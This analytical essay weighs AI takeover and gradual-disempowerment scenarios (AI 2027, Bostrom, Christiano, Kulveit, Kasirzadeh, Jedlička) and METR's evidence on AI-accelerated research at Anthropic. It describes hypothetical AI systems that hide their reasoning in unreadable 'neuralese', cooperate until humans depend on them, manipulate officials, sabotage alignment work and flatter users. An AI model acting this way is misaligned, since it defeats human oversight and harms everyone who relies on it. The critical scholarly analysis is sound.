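Exercises and expert comments can expose a step that nobody finds believable, but they can't show how often a step happens. Even 25 groups may produce similar stories because they share assumptions. A chain of believable steps can also be unlikely as a whole. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that their scenario is one of many possible futures. The date is also uncertain. Their single most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or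 AI that can do nearly everything people can) was 2027, but AI 2027's *Footnotes* put their median estimates between 2028 and 2035.

The evidence is best for the early part of the scenario. For the period up to the end of 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, and they had to estimate how much this would change those trends. They thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than they describe.

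The forecast for the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do any programming task as well as a leading company's best engineer but faster and more cheaply, uses measurements by the research organisation METR. The length of programming task that AI could complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doubling kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person years. That is an extrapolation from observed data, but the forecast date also depends on a guess about how long the tasks would have to be before a system counted as a superhuman coder.

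The next milestones are a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027, a superintelligent AI researcher in November and an artificial superintelligence in December. Most of this order follows from how the milestones are defined, rather than from a discovery about how AI develops. The superhuman researcher must be able to do everything the superhuman coder can, plus all the other thinking that AI research involves. An artificial superintelligence must be much better than the best people at every mental task, including AI research. A system that was excellent at choosing experiments but bad at programming would speed up research without reaching any of the milestones.

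Kokotajlo and colleagues mainly forecast the time between milestones. They estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, then divided that time by how much they expected AI to speed up the work. If people would need five years and AI made them ten times faster, the gap would be six months. Researchers can measure this kind of speed-up in a laboratory today, but its size at later milestones had to be estimated by judgement. The AI 2027 notes describe the fourfold speed-up for Agent-3 as an "uncertain best guess".

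People lose oversight in the story for two reasons, and the first is much better supported. If a system produces in a day what people need several days to check, unchecked work will pile up whatever the system's goals are. People could slow the system down, but they would have a growing reason not to. The second reason is that Agent-3 and its successors think in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that people can't read, where earlier models wrote out their reasoning in words. In AI 2027's view, no leading company used neuralese in its best models when the scenario was published, but it would look much more worthwhile by April 2027. Even without neuralese, AI 2027 says, models might come to reason in some other way that people can't follow, such as an artificial language. But if the systems that first automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier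 to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

From the committee's vote onwards, the scenario has no trends left to extend. The decision to carry on despite the warning depends on competition with China, as in many older scenarios. The step from trusted adviser to ruler depends on Agent-5's ability to persuade people and on its choice to work within the political system, because in December 2027 people could probably still shut it down if it attempted an open coup. The reasoning behind that choice is again Bostrom's argument about incentives. An analogy with the Spanish conqueror Hernán Cortés, who defeated the Aztecs with armies made up mainly of their local enemies, explains why the story's officials fear that a rogue AI might find allies, but it doesn't show that an AI could do the same.

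The organisation behind the scenario, AI Futures Project, has since changed some of these assumptions. In its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong American rivals only one month behind it, whereas in the original story its competitors were three to nine months behind. The new version also departs from the shutdown of Agent-4 in the slowdown ending. These revisions are sensible, but they show that later events depend on how many companies are near the front, which has little to do with how capable the AI is.

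### Are the key steps only asserted?

Critics often complain that takeover stories merely assert the steps that most need an argument. According to one older critique of essays by the AI researchers Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, such accounts tend to assume that high intelligence automatically brings rapid science, decisive weapons and mass manipulation.

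Each of them is open to doubt. The number of academic papers published per year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, without any clear acceleration in scientific or economic progress, so a shortage of researchers may not be the main limit on science. New weapons need factories, materials and tests as well as ideas, and the F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from its initial design to production at scale. Manipulation depends on social skills, which people learn over years of contact with others, and plenty of very intelligent people never become good at it.

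Defenders reply that intelligence can replace some of the testing. A researcher who begins with better hypotheses needs fewer experiments, and one who thinks a hundred times faster spends less time between them. AI systems also learn from the internet and from conversations with millions of people, so they have had plenty of chances to learn how to persuade. These replies show that the steps are possible, but showing that they are likely would require measuring how far intelligence can replace experiments in the relevant fields, which probably differs between software and weapons.

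This criticism applies less to Kokotajlo and colleagues than to most. In their scenario, 200,000 superhuman programmers speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns from extra programming. Robots are built in factories with human workers. For the slowdown ending, they roughly estimate that converting a tenth of US car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, since the United States makes about a million cars a month. They give much less support for Agent-5's political skill. They write that it is better at office politics than any group of people, and attribute this to its general intelligence and its access to the company's messages.

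### Physical logistics and the chess reply

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that superintelligence is possible but criticises how extinction scenarios describe their final stage. They spend tens of thousands of words on how AI becomes superintelligent and misaligned, but only two or three vague paragraphs on how it kills everyone. Moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and Kaveh thinks that preparing a coordinated worldwide attack without detection is logistically impossible.

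The description of the ending is fair, because the race ending covers the killing of nearly all of humanity in about one paragraph, with nothing on who makes the biological weapons, how anyone tests them or why no one notices. The objection about moving material is weaker, because governments invite Consensus-1's factories in and investors pay for them, so it doesn't have to hide them.

The force of the objection also depends on whether it targets the story's claim that people lose control around the end of 2027 or its claim that they die in 2030. If the biological attack failed, there would still have been a takeover. But logistics could undermine the earlier date as well. At the end of 2027, people still have the nuclear weapons and most of the physical power, so the AI's position depends on officials continuing to trust it. In the story, that trust has to last about two years, until the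 robots take over. If the factories took 20 years to build, that trust would have to survive several elections, many changes of staff and many audits.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, defines a "Bostromian superintelligence gap" as the time between AGI and an AI that could produce a century's worth of technological progress in one year *if* it independently controlled resources such as laboratories and factories. This definition helps show what is missing from the argument, because an AI could reach that level of capability without controlling any factories. Gaining control of them is a separate transition, and Kaveh's objection is strongest there.

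Kaveh describes and rejects a general answer that defenders of takeover scenarios give to objections of this kind. Someone who plays chess against a much stronger opponent can't predict the opponent's moves but can predict who will win. In the same way, the defenders argue, we may be unable to say how a superintelligence would defeat humanity and still be confident that it would. Bostrom argues similarly in *Superintelligence* that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any people could think of, so it makes more sense to ask what outcome it would bring about than what methods it would use.

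The argument that a takeover can be predicted even if its route can't has some merit, because a flaw in one imagined method doesn't rule out a takeover. But anyone who relies on this argument must give up most of the sequence, including the prediction that the AI will first advise officials, then obtain factories and then build weapons. Neither finding a flaw in one of those steps nor seeing it happen would then be evidence for or against the theory.

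A defender of staged scenarios could claim only a rough order of stages. In chess, a strong player's individual moves are unpredictable, but the player usually wins material or gains a better position before giving checkmate. Players know this from millions of recorded games. The corresponding claim about takeovers is that the AI gains enough power to win before it wins, which only restates the definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

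Chess players can predict that the stronger player will win partly because both sides start with the same pieces. A chess engine that starts with only its king and a few pawns will lose to a competent amateur. People start with nearly all the factories, armies and power stations, so the prediction that a superintelligence would win depends on how many of these it already controls or could get. To estimate that, defenders of the prediction have to examine the earlier transitions, in which companies and governments give AI systems access and stop checking what they do.

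Kokotajlo and colleagues took a riskier approach than the chess reply by making concrete predictions, so that people could later check who had been right. Their sequence could be proved wrong, but its concreteness also makes it useful to a government looking for warning signs. A government persuaded by the chess reply would have no reason to wait for robot factories or any other late sign before acting, because the AI might never need them. Such a government would have to concentrate on what it lets AI systems control in the first place.

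## Scenarios in which humans lose influence without a seizure

The takeovers in Bostrom's theory and *AI 2027* both depend on people giving AI systems access to offices, factories and armies. In another group of scenarios, this handover is enough for people to lose control, and no AI system has to plan a takeover or win a fight. People delegate work and decisions because each delegation benefits them, and they lose control as a side effect.

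### Christiano's two failure stories

*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes two ways AI could go wrong. One begins with the gap between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. Trial and error can find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not ways to help him work out whether he *should*, because no quick test shows whether that help was any good. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it helps persuaders more than advisers.

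The same thing would then happen across society. Police forces would get better at reducing complaints, if necessary by suppressing them. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking that their money was changing the world. People would spot many of these failures and choose better targets, but eventually the system would become too complex for them to correct, and machines pursuing measurable targets would do that job too. Many people would get richer for a while, so Christiano expects honest disagreement about whether anything was wrong.

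In the other story, training also produces systems that seek influence for themselves and, like Bostrom's superintelligence, cooperate at first. They stop cooperating once society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or a natural disaster could then set off a chain of failures. Humans could also lose control quietly, and generals might give an order and find that nothing carries it out.

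Dependence on automation has to come before this kind of collapse, since the failure of machines can't ruin a society that doesn't rely on them. Badly chosen targets don't have to come before it, because influence-seeking systems could also appear in a society that chose its targets well. Christiano expects the two problems to interact, and thinks both might play out inside a single AI laboratory if progress is very fast. He also grants that any precise picture of the catastrophe is very unlikely to come true.

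### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues turned a similar worry into an explicit argument that doesn't need a power-seeking AI. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice, summarises its six claims, which run roughly as follows:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, serve human interests tolerably well.
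2. Several things keep them that way, including votes, consumers' choices and the systems' need for human labour and thinking.
3. Systems that rely on AI instead of people will serve people less well.
4. AI may win important roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, which could make the systems serve people even worse.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow.
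6. People could therefore lose their influence gradually, perhaps for good, and in the extreme case die out.

Institutions sometimes fail people, for example by waging wars or allowing pollution. 80,000 Hours defends the argument's starting point by noting that humanity has still become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. The rest of the argument depends on these results having been good *because* institutions needed people, but the record shows only that they have been good on balance.

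Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from implicit ones, which exist because institutions need people's participation. A government that wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who are willing to shoot, and a company that treats its staff badly may lose them. Nobody designed these limits as safeguards, so AI could remove them while elections and consumer choice remain in place.

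How much that would matter depends on how much the implicit limits contribute now. If elections alone keep a government responsive, replacing its clerks and soldiers with AI will change little. But if governments respect election results only because they would otherwise face strikes and disobedient officials, replacing them would weaken the vote too. To find out, researchers would have to compare governments that hold similar elections but need their citizens to different degrees. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes offer a partial comparison.

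In these scenarios, people hand over control because of competition. In an illustration by 80,000 Hours, a financial firm adopts AI traders because they beat human ones, and politicians adopt AI advisers because they help win elections. These early users gain power, so their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board goes against its AI's advice and the share price falls sharply. Officials find that they don't understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. Signs that the systems are pursuing some proxy for success at people's expense appear only after this.

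Parts of this order are logically necessary, since a company can't depend on AI advisers before it has any. But two steps need evidence, the one from using AI to treating people worse and the one from a partial loss of influence to a loss that people can't reverse.

### What the economic figures show

The best-documented part of the argument is how much the economy depends on people today, both as workers and as consumers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour receives close to 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and that consumer spending makes up close to 70% of it. These figures overlap because the first measures income and the second measures spending, and workers spend much of their pay as consumers.

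They don't show what would happen if labour's share fell to, say, 10%. The owners of the machines might collect the income and spend it, so that consumer spending stayed near 70% but a small minority did most of it. The state might tax the owners and share out the money, so that most people kept their purchasing power without jobs. Or companies run by AI might put nearly all their income into more machines. Consumer spending would then shrink along with wages, and the economy would produce less and less of what people want.

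Only the last of these futures disempowers everyone. A falling labour share could occur in all three, so it would be weak evidence by itself that the process had begun. A fall in both figures would be more worrying, though a country can also consume less for a while because it is investing in things people will enjoy later.

### When losses reinforce each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. For example, an AI-run company might pay for entertainment that makes its products seem indispensable. Voters who love the products might then oppose taxes on the company, which could leave it more money to spend on such entertainment.

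Such a loop makes a loss bigger, but not necessarily total. Suppose that people start with 100 points of economic influence and lose 10. Through the effects on culture and the state, they then lose another 5 points in the economy, then 2.5, and so on, for a total loss of 20 points. If each loss is instead 10% larger than the one before, they will have nothing left after eight rounds. Both loops are "mutually reinforcing", and nobody has measured which kind the real one would be.

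The loop also doesn't explain how the first 10 points disappear, which needs a separate argument in at least one of the three areas. And a loss that has run its full course may still be reversible if something outside the loop counteracts it, such as a foreign government, a financial crash or a revolt.

### From relative to absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative* disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may be richer than ever. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need. Jedlička notes that their paper compares absolutely disempowered people to cattle on an industrial farm, because they would have so little say in decisions.

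People's share of the economy can shrink for a long time while they grow richer. In an economy that produces 100 units a year, people might control 90. If AI expanded output to 2,000 units and people's share fell to 10%, they would have 200 units, more than twice as many as before. They would become poorer only if their share fell below 4.5% or the things they need became much more expensive. For example, if AI-run companies competed for land and energy and tripled the price of everything people buy, those 200 units would buy only what about 67 did before, less than the 90 they started with.

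So relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, and the order follows almost from logic alone, because people who still held most of the power would hardly let themselves starve. But the argument doesn't show that the first usually leads to the second, or how long that would take. The growth that makes people's share small also makes it cheaper to keep them comfortable. Whether anyone would do so depends on who makes the decisions by then and what they want.

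Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe in itself, so their argument doesn't need this last step. Not everyone would call that loss a catastrophe, and 80,000 Hours mentions that some versions of it could look like a utopia, with benevolent AI systems managing a society of happy people.

### Would the people at the top lose power too?

Many critics accept that most people could lose influence but doubt that everyone would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025, argues this in detail. If wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. They can tell AI systems to invest it for them, and governments can tax whatever the AI systems earn for themselves. If AI systems are aligned, the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states will have truthful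 advisers far more intelligent than themselves, so it is hard to see why they would compete until they had all lost control. The notes include a guess that scenarios in which aligned AI still leaves every human powerless are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual disempowerment* thought the argument was missing steps. They asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people are starving while the country builds gold statues of AI gods. The commenter wanted a simple scenario, even a caricature, in which each step seemed plausible and power ended up with AI systems instead of dictators or shareholders.

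One of the paper's co-authors was sympathetic, conceding that the paper doesn't say much about how gradual disempowerment relates to takeover. The co-author was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it makes a takeover more likely. On that view, the slow loss of influence is more an early stage of AI takeover scenarios than a separate route to catastrophe.

Kulveit gave a firmer answer in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Shares have value only while a state enforces property rights, so the state would matter more in an economy without wages. People can also own money in name without having any say over it. Officials have collected customs duties in the English king's name since about the 13th century. The king once had a large say in setting the duties and spending the revenue, but now he has almost none, although the tax authority is still called His Majesty's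 Revenue and Customs. In Kulveit's view, presidents and chief executives are already closer to servants than masters of their institutions. An AI that worked faithfully for the American state would not necessarily obey the president.

Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power so gently. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and Louis XVI's execution in France showed later British kings what might happen if they refused to give up power. If the commenter is right, the analogy supports the part of Kulveit's order in which people can keep formal power after losing real power. But it also links the loss of real power to violence, which makes that loss look more like a takeover.

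There was a similar exchange about culture. According to the notes, people with money will probably remain in charge of culture because they decide what to buy. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what they want to buy. A commenter said that Louis XVI's court read Voltaire, a critic of its privileges, because hardly anyone on its own side was as witty. The commenter doubted that AI would lead to a similar shortage, since even a small budget might be enough to produce pro-human material as engaging as anything on the other side.

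In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), Kulveit had complained that objectors in such debates keep moving the burden to whichever part of society is not under discussion. The August notes do this to some extent, arguing that culture is safe because people will still have money, and that people will still have money partly because the state can tax AI. But the notes similarly complain that the paper's case about culture seems to assume that people have already lost the economy. Both complaints could be correct. If the economy, culture and the state support one another, people may be fairly secure while all three are sound and in serious trouble once one of them fails. Neither side has shown how large a disruption it would take to move people from security to serious trouble.

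They also disagree about what people would notice and when. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them, so most of the work on it can wait. Waiting works only if the damage becomes visible while people can still repair it. In the illustration by 80,000 Hours, the board and the officials lose the ability to change course before the signs of harm appear. The order of these two stages could differ between institutions. A school that taught badly with AI might see its exam results fall within a year, whereas a defence ministry might learn only in a war that its officers could no longer do without their AI systems.

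Another difficulty, according to the notes, is that gradual disempowerment is most distinctive if AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, and that state may not last. Companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment research. If these systems were reasonably well aligned, they would soon improve their successors. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of a power-seeking AI. But the middle state might persist because customers may prefer AI systems that flatter them. Companies would then have little reason to sell truthful ones, and people would miss the warnings. The notes describe this story as coherent and more convincing than expected, though still less likely than the alternatives.

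### From small failures to collapse

Gradual disempowerment can end quietly. Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway ends in a crash, which she explains with systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. The process has four steps:

1. *Perturbation.* Something goes wrong in one place, such as a bug in an AI model.
2. *Propagation.* The effects spread through existing connections, for example to other programs that use the model's output.
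3. *Cascade.* The effects grow as they spread. One failure overloads the next component, or an error circulates and gets larger each time.
4. *Collapse.* The system passes a threshold and changes abruptly, as a glass shatters under increasing pressure.

People have seen such chains in other systems. The failure of one power station can bring down an electrical grid, and a small trading error can set off a series of automated trades. These observations make it reasonable to expect the same of networks of AI systems. But engineers usually restore power within days. For the accumulative hypothesis to hold, many disturbances must also wear society down until it can no longer recover from the next one.

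Kasirzadeh offers a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, AI assistants run much of daily life. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals break into home networks through smart fridges and mirrors. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth, and governments have failed to introduce an adequate basic income. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one.

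Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the financial markets, and riots follow. People no longer trust what they hear, so governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail in the unfamiliar conditions. Countries preoccupied with their own crises can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may not recover.

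Kasirzadeh doesn't present the story's numbers as forecasts. Even so, the story is an awkward illustration of the hypothesis that a *modest* shock could destroy a weakened society, because simultaneous blackouts across three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too. To show what the earlier damage contributed, the story would need a second version in which a society with trusted media, secure networks and less inequality recovers from the same attack.

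Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can become global, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it does little to show that a collapse would be irreversible.

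Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms and predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and is a reason to build monitoring systems and simulations that can warn when society is nearing a critical threshold. She leaves the values of those thresholds to other research, so her diagram of the two pathways has no units of time and is meant only to show their shapes.

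Because of that gap, the hypothesis can be made to fit any outcome. A defender can say that a society that recovers from a shock had not yet reached the threshold, and that if it collapses, the threshold must have been lower. Rostow's preconditions for economic growth had the same problem. A threshold stated in advance, such as the number of days without power after which a city's hospitals can't resume normal work, would make at least one link in the chain testable.

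### The missing resistance

In August 2026, Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticised the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit's group, mainly for leaving out negative feedback. Both accounts describe how losses reinforce one another, but in his reading they show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

He attributes this to technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He counters it with an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through. People also decide who funds the next invention, as governments did when they funded nuclear weapons and the early internet.

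History gives him reason to expect opposition. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines that threatened their livelihoods. In the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. Ideas can also turn grievances into organised movements. Marx predicted a conflict between workers and capitalists, and Marxists used his prediction to help bring one about.

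Jedlička sees the beginnings of something similar now. A few people have gone on hunger strike against the development of advanced AI, and others have tried to sabotage models by poisoning their training data. Hollywood writers' demands in their 2023 strike included rules on AI. He accepts that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, but points out that many of the workers under threat this time are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Protests could also grow by taking up other grievances, such as surveillance. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have mostly lost from it.

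Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results across countries, because the European Union has strict AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, China's government tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Single political decisions can have lasting effects too. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a commercial dispute over the width of railway tracks, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others in the United States. A worldwide and permanent loss of human influence would have to happen despite all this variation.

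His last group of mechanisms is psychological. In one study he cites, young children bonded strongly within days with robots that couldn't speak, and used them for comfort while their mothers were away. People who grow up with such companions may defend AI. But people who feel that something is taking away their freedom often try to win it back, which psychologists call reactance, so the same household assistant could make some people loyal to AI and others radically opposed to it.

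Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because the scenarios do include resistance. In Kasirzadeh's, people resist surveillance, but this leads governments to watch them more closely. Her story also has riots and rival blocs, and her diagram allows for temporary recoveries. Christiano expects popular movements for reform and expects states to "put on the brakes". But these accounts don't give a good reason to think that resistance would nearly always fail or make matters worse.

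### Reasons to expect resistance to fail

Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* that states that slow down on AI will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. How quickly depends on how much growth they give up. If a state that embraces AI grows by 10% a year and a cautious one of the same size grows by 2%, the first economy will be twice as large after about nine years. If they grow by 3% and 2%, it will take about 70 years. Caution would therefore be a severe competitive disadvantage in a world where AI transforms growth, but states would have plenty of room for it before then. Cautious states could also form a bloc and limit trade with the others, or persuade them to agree on common rules.

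AI may also strengthen the police and the army. Jedlička observes that Kulveit and colleagues give little space to open conflict and assume that AI-enhanced security forces could prevent a revolution. In 1812 the British government needed thousands of soldiers to put down the Luddites, and soldiers can refuse to shoot at their neighbours, while machines might not refuse. This seems a strong reason to expect later revolts to fail, but it is a weaker reason to expect *all* humans to lose power, because security forces that obey their rulers would keep those rulers in charge.

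Defenders can add that machine-breakers did not stop industrialisation, and Jedlička agrees that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians he cites on both revolts, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the Swing Riots. Resistance can also change how a technology affects people without preventing its use, and that may be enough to keep one stage from leading to the next.

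The best reply to Jedlička comes from the central premise of gradual disempowerment. Strikes work because employers need workers. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI because the studios still needed people to write scripts. If AI removes that need, it will also weaken workers' power to resist, and historical strikes will become a poor guide to future ones. But AI would remove the need in some jobs long before others, so workers who were still essential might strike on behalf of those who weren't. Resistance therefore has a much better chance if it begins while institutions still depend on people.

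### Upheaval before the technology arrives

Writers about the future often use *singularity* for the moment when AI surpasses people and progress becomes explosive, and they expect society to change with it. Jedlička proposes a separate *social singularity*, a sudden break in society caused by people *expecting* the technical one, and thinks it may well begin early. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest or slow regulation would not count.

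Expectations can certainly have such effects. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and it will fail, even if it was sound. A belief that AI will soon take over could likewise drive governments to race to build AI, or to ban it. Social upheaval would then come first and advanced AI later or never, reversing the usual order of the stages. For now, this order is also reasoned rather than observed, since the hunger strikes and lawmaking of recent years fall well short of the break that Jedlička describes.

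He says his historical analogies are mainly heuristic, meaning they suggest what to look for but don't show that AI will repeat the past. His list of mechanisms is incomplete, and he has not turned it into a procedure for building scenarios. He gives no dates or probabilities. He acknowledges that an uprising might strengthen the existing order if the authorities crushed it. Societies have often corrected themselves, but he warns against relying on that record, because we are looking back from a society that survived. He also doesn't rule out an AI takeover attempt, or a long period in which events follow the gradual scenarios quite closely until unrest suddenly interrupts them.

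These concessions make the critique more credible, but they also show that its theory fits almost any future, a weakness it shares with what it criticizes. The theory is consistent with people becoming attached to AI or angry at it, with revolution or repression, and with an AI race or a ban. The critique gives good reasons to doubt that events must follow one path, but it doesn't show which path is more likely.

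If Jedlička is right about expectations, the scenarios will also be harder to test. Suppose reading about gradual disempowerment leads people to pass laws that keep humans in important jobs. People then keep their influence, and the predicted stages never arrive. That would not show that the stages were in the wrong order, or that they would not have followed one another if nobody had acted. To find out, researchers would need to compare places that passed such laws with places that did not.

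## Evidence on AI-accelerated research and on misbehaving AI systems

Scenarios in which an AI system seizes power are somewhat easier to test, because some of their early transitions are already happening inside AI companies. These companies have handed much of their research to AI, and outside evaluators have begun to measure whether this speeds up progress. Experiments and accidents have also produced some evidence about how models acquire unwanted aims and how they misbehave.

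### The measurement at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on AI-accelerated research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing some 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

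METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measurement uses an index that combines many tests into one score per model. Since October 2025, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

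The estimate depends partly on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. That reading is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included.

The acceleration alone doesn't show that AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the reason. Its staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but they call this substantially uncertain and think other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. The public has figures for the acceleration, but outsiders can't check this guess and must rely mainly on METR's judgment about the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had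 found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redactions.

Progress at Anthropic has also sped up without much help from AI. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, was a large jump in capability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as crediting the gains it could identify to human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who had received no significant help from the AI models of the time. Someone who saw only the scores might have mistaken the jump for the start of AI-driven acceleration.

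### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, uses a simple model to show why.

A model's capability depends on its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the growth in capability, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. But researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows only with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times for the start of the speed-up. The figure today would be higher, perhaps ten, because faster research uses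 up the easy ideas faster.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. The two figures are close but only weakly support each other. Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't confirm that it did. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately.

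Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That doesn't make research eight times faster, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates that the increase still implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

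### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets it when it observes *or expects* overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to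 2.9, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. That statement is compatible with the announcement, which was about where the research is heading rather than about a single model.

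Counting expectations is sensible in a safety policy, because a warning that comes only after the event is not much use. But counting them makes the announcement a forecast. The announcement adds Anthropic's opinion to METR's measurement, and anyone who later cites it as proof that the stage had arrived by November 2026 will be misstating what the company said.

### Why Google DeepMind found no speed-up

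Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

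Both companies could be right, because writing code may not be what limits the speed of research. Suppose coding takes up 30% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 73% as long, so it goes about 1.4 times as fast. If the team spends most of the remaining time waiting for a turn on the company's chips, even a perfect programmer couldn't speed the project up much more. "Production code" may also include much software that has little to do with AI research.

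Each company also has its own index. METR's estimate is 1.4 when it includes other developers' models and higher for Anthropic's models alone. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

Perhaps the companies really do differ, because Anthropic has handed more of the research itself to AI. Google DeepMind would then be a case in which the earlier stage has occurred and the later one has not followed, at least not yet. Scenario writers rarely collect such cases. But two companies are a tiny sample, and both chose how much to use AI. A company could learn far more by randomly assigning some research teams to work without AI for a few months, though none is likely to volunteer while competing with the others.

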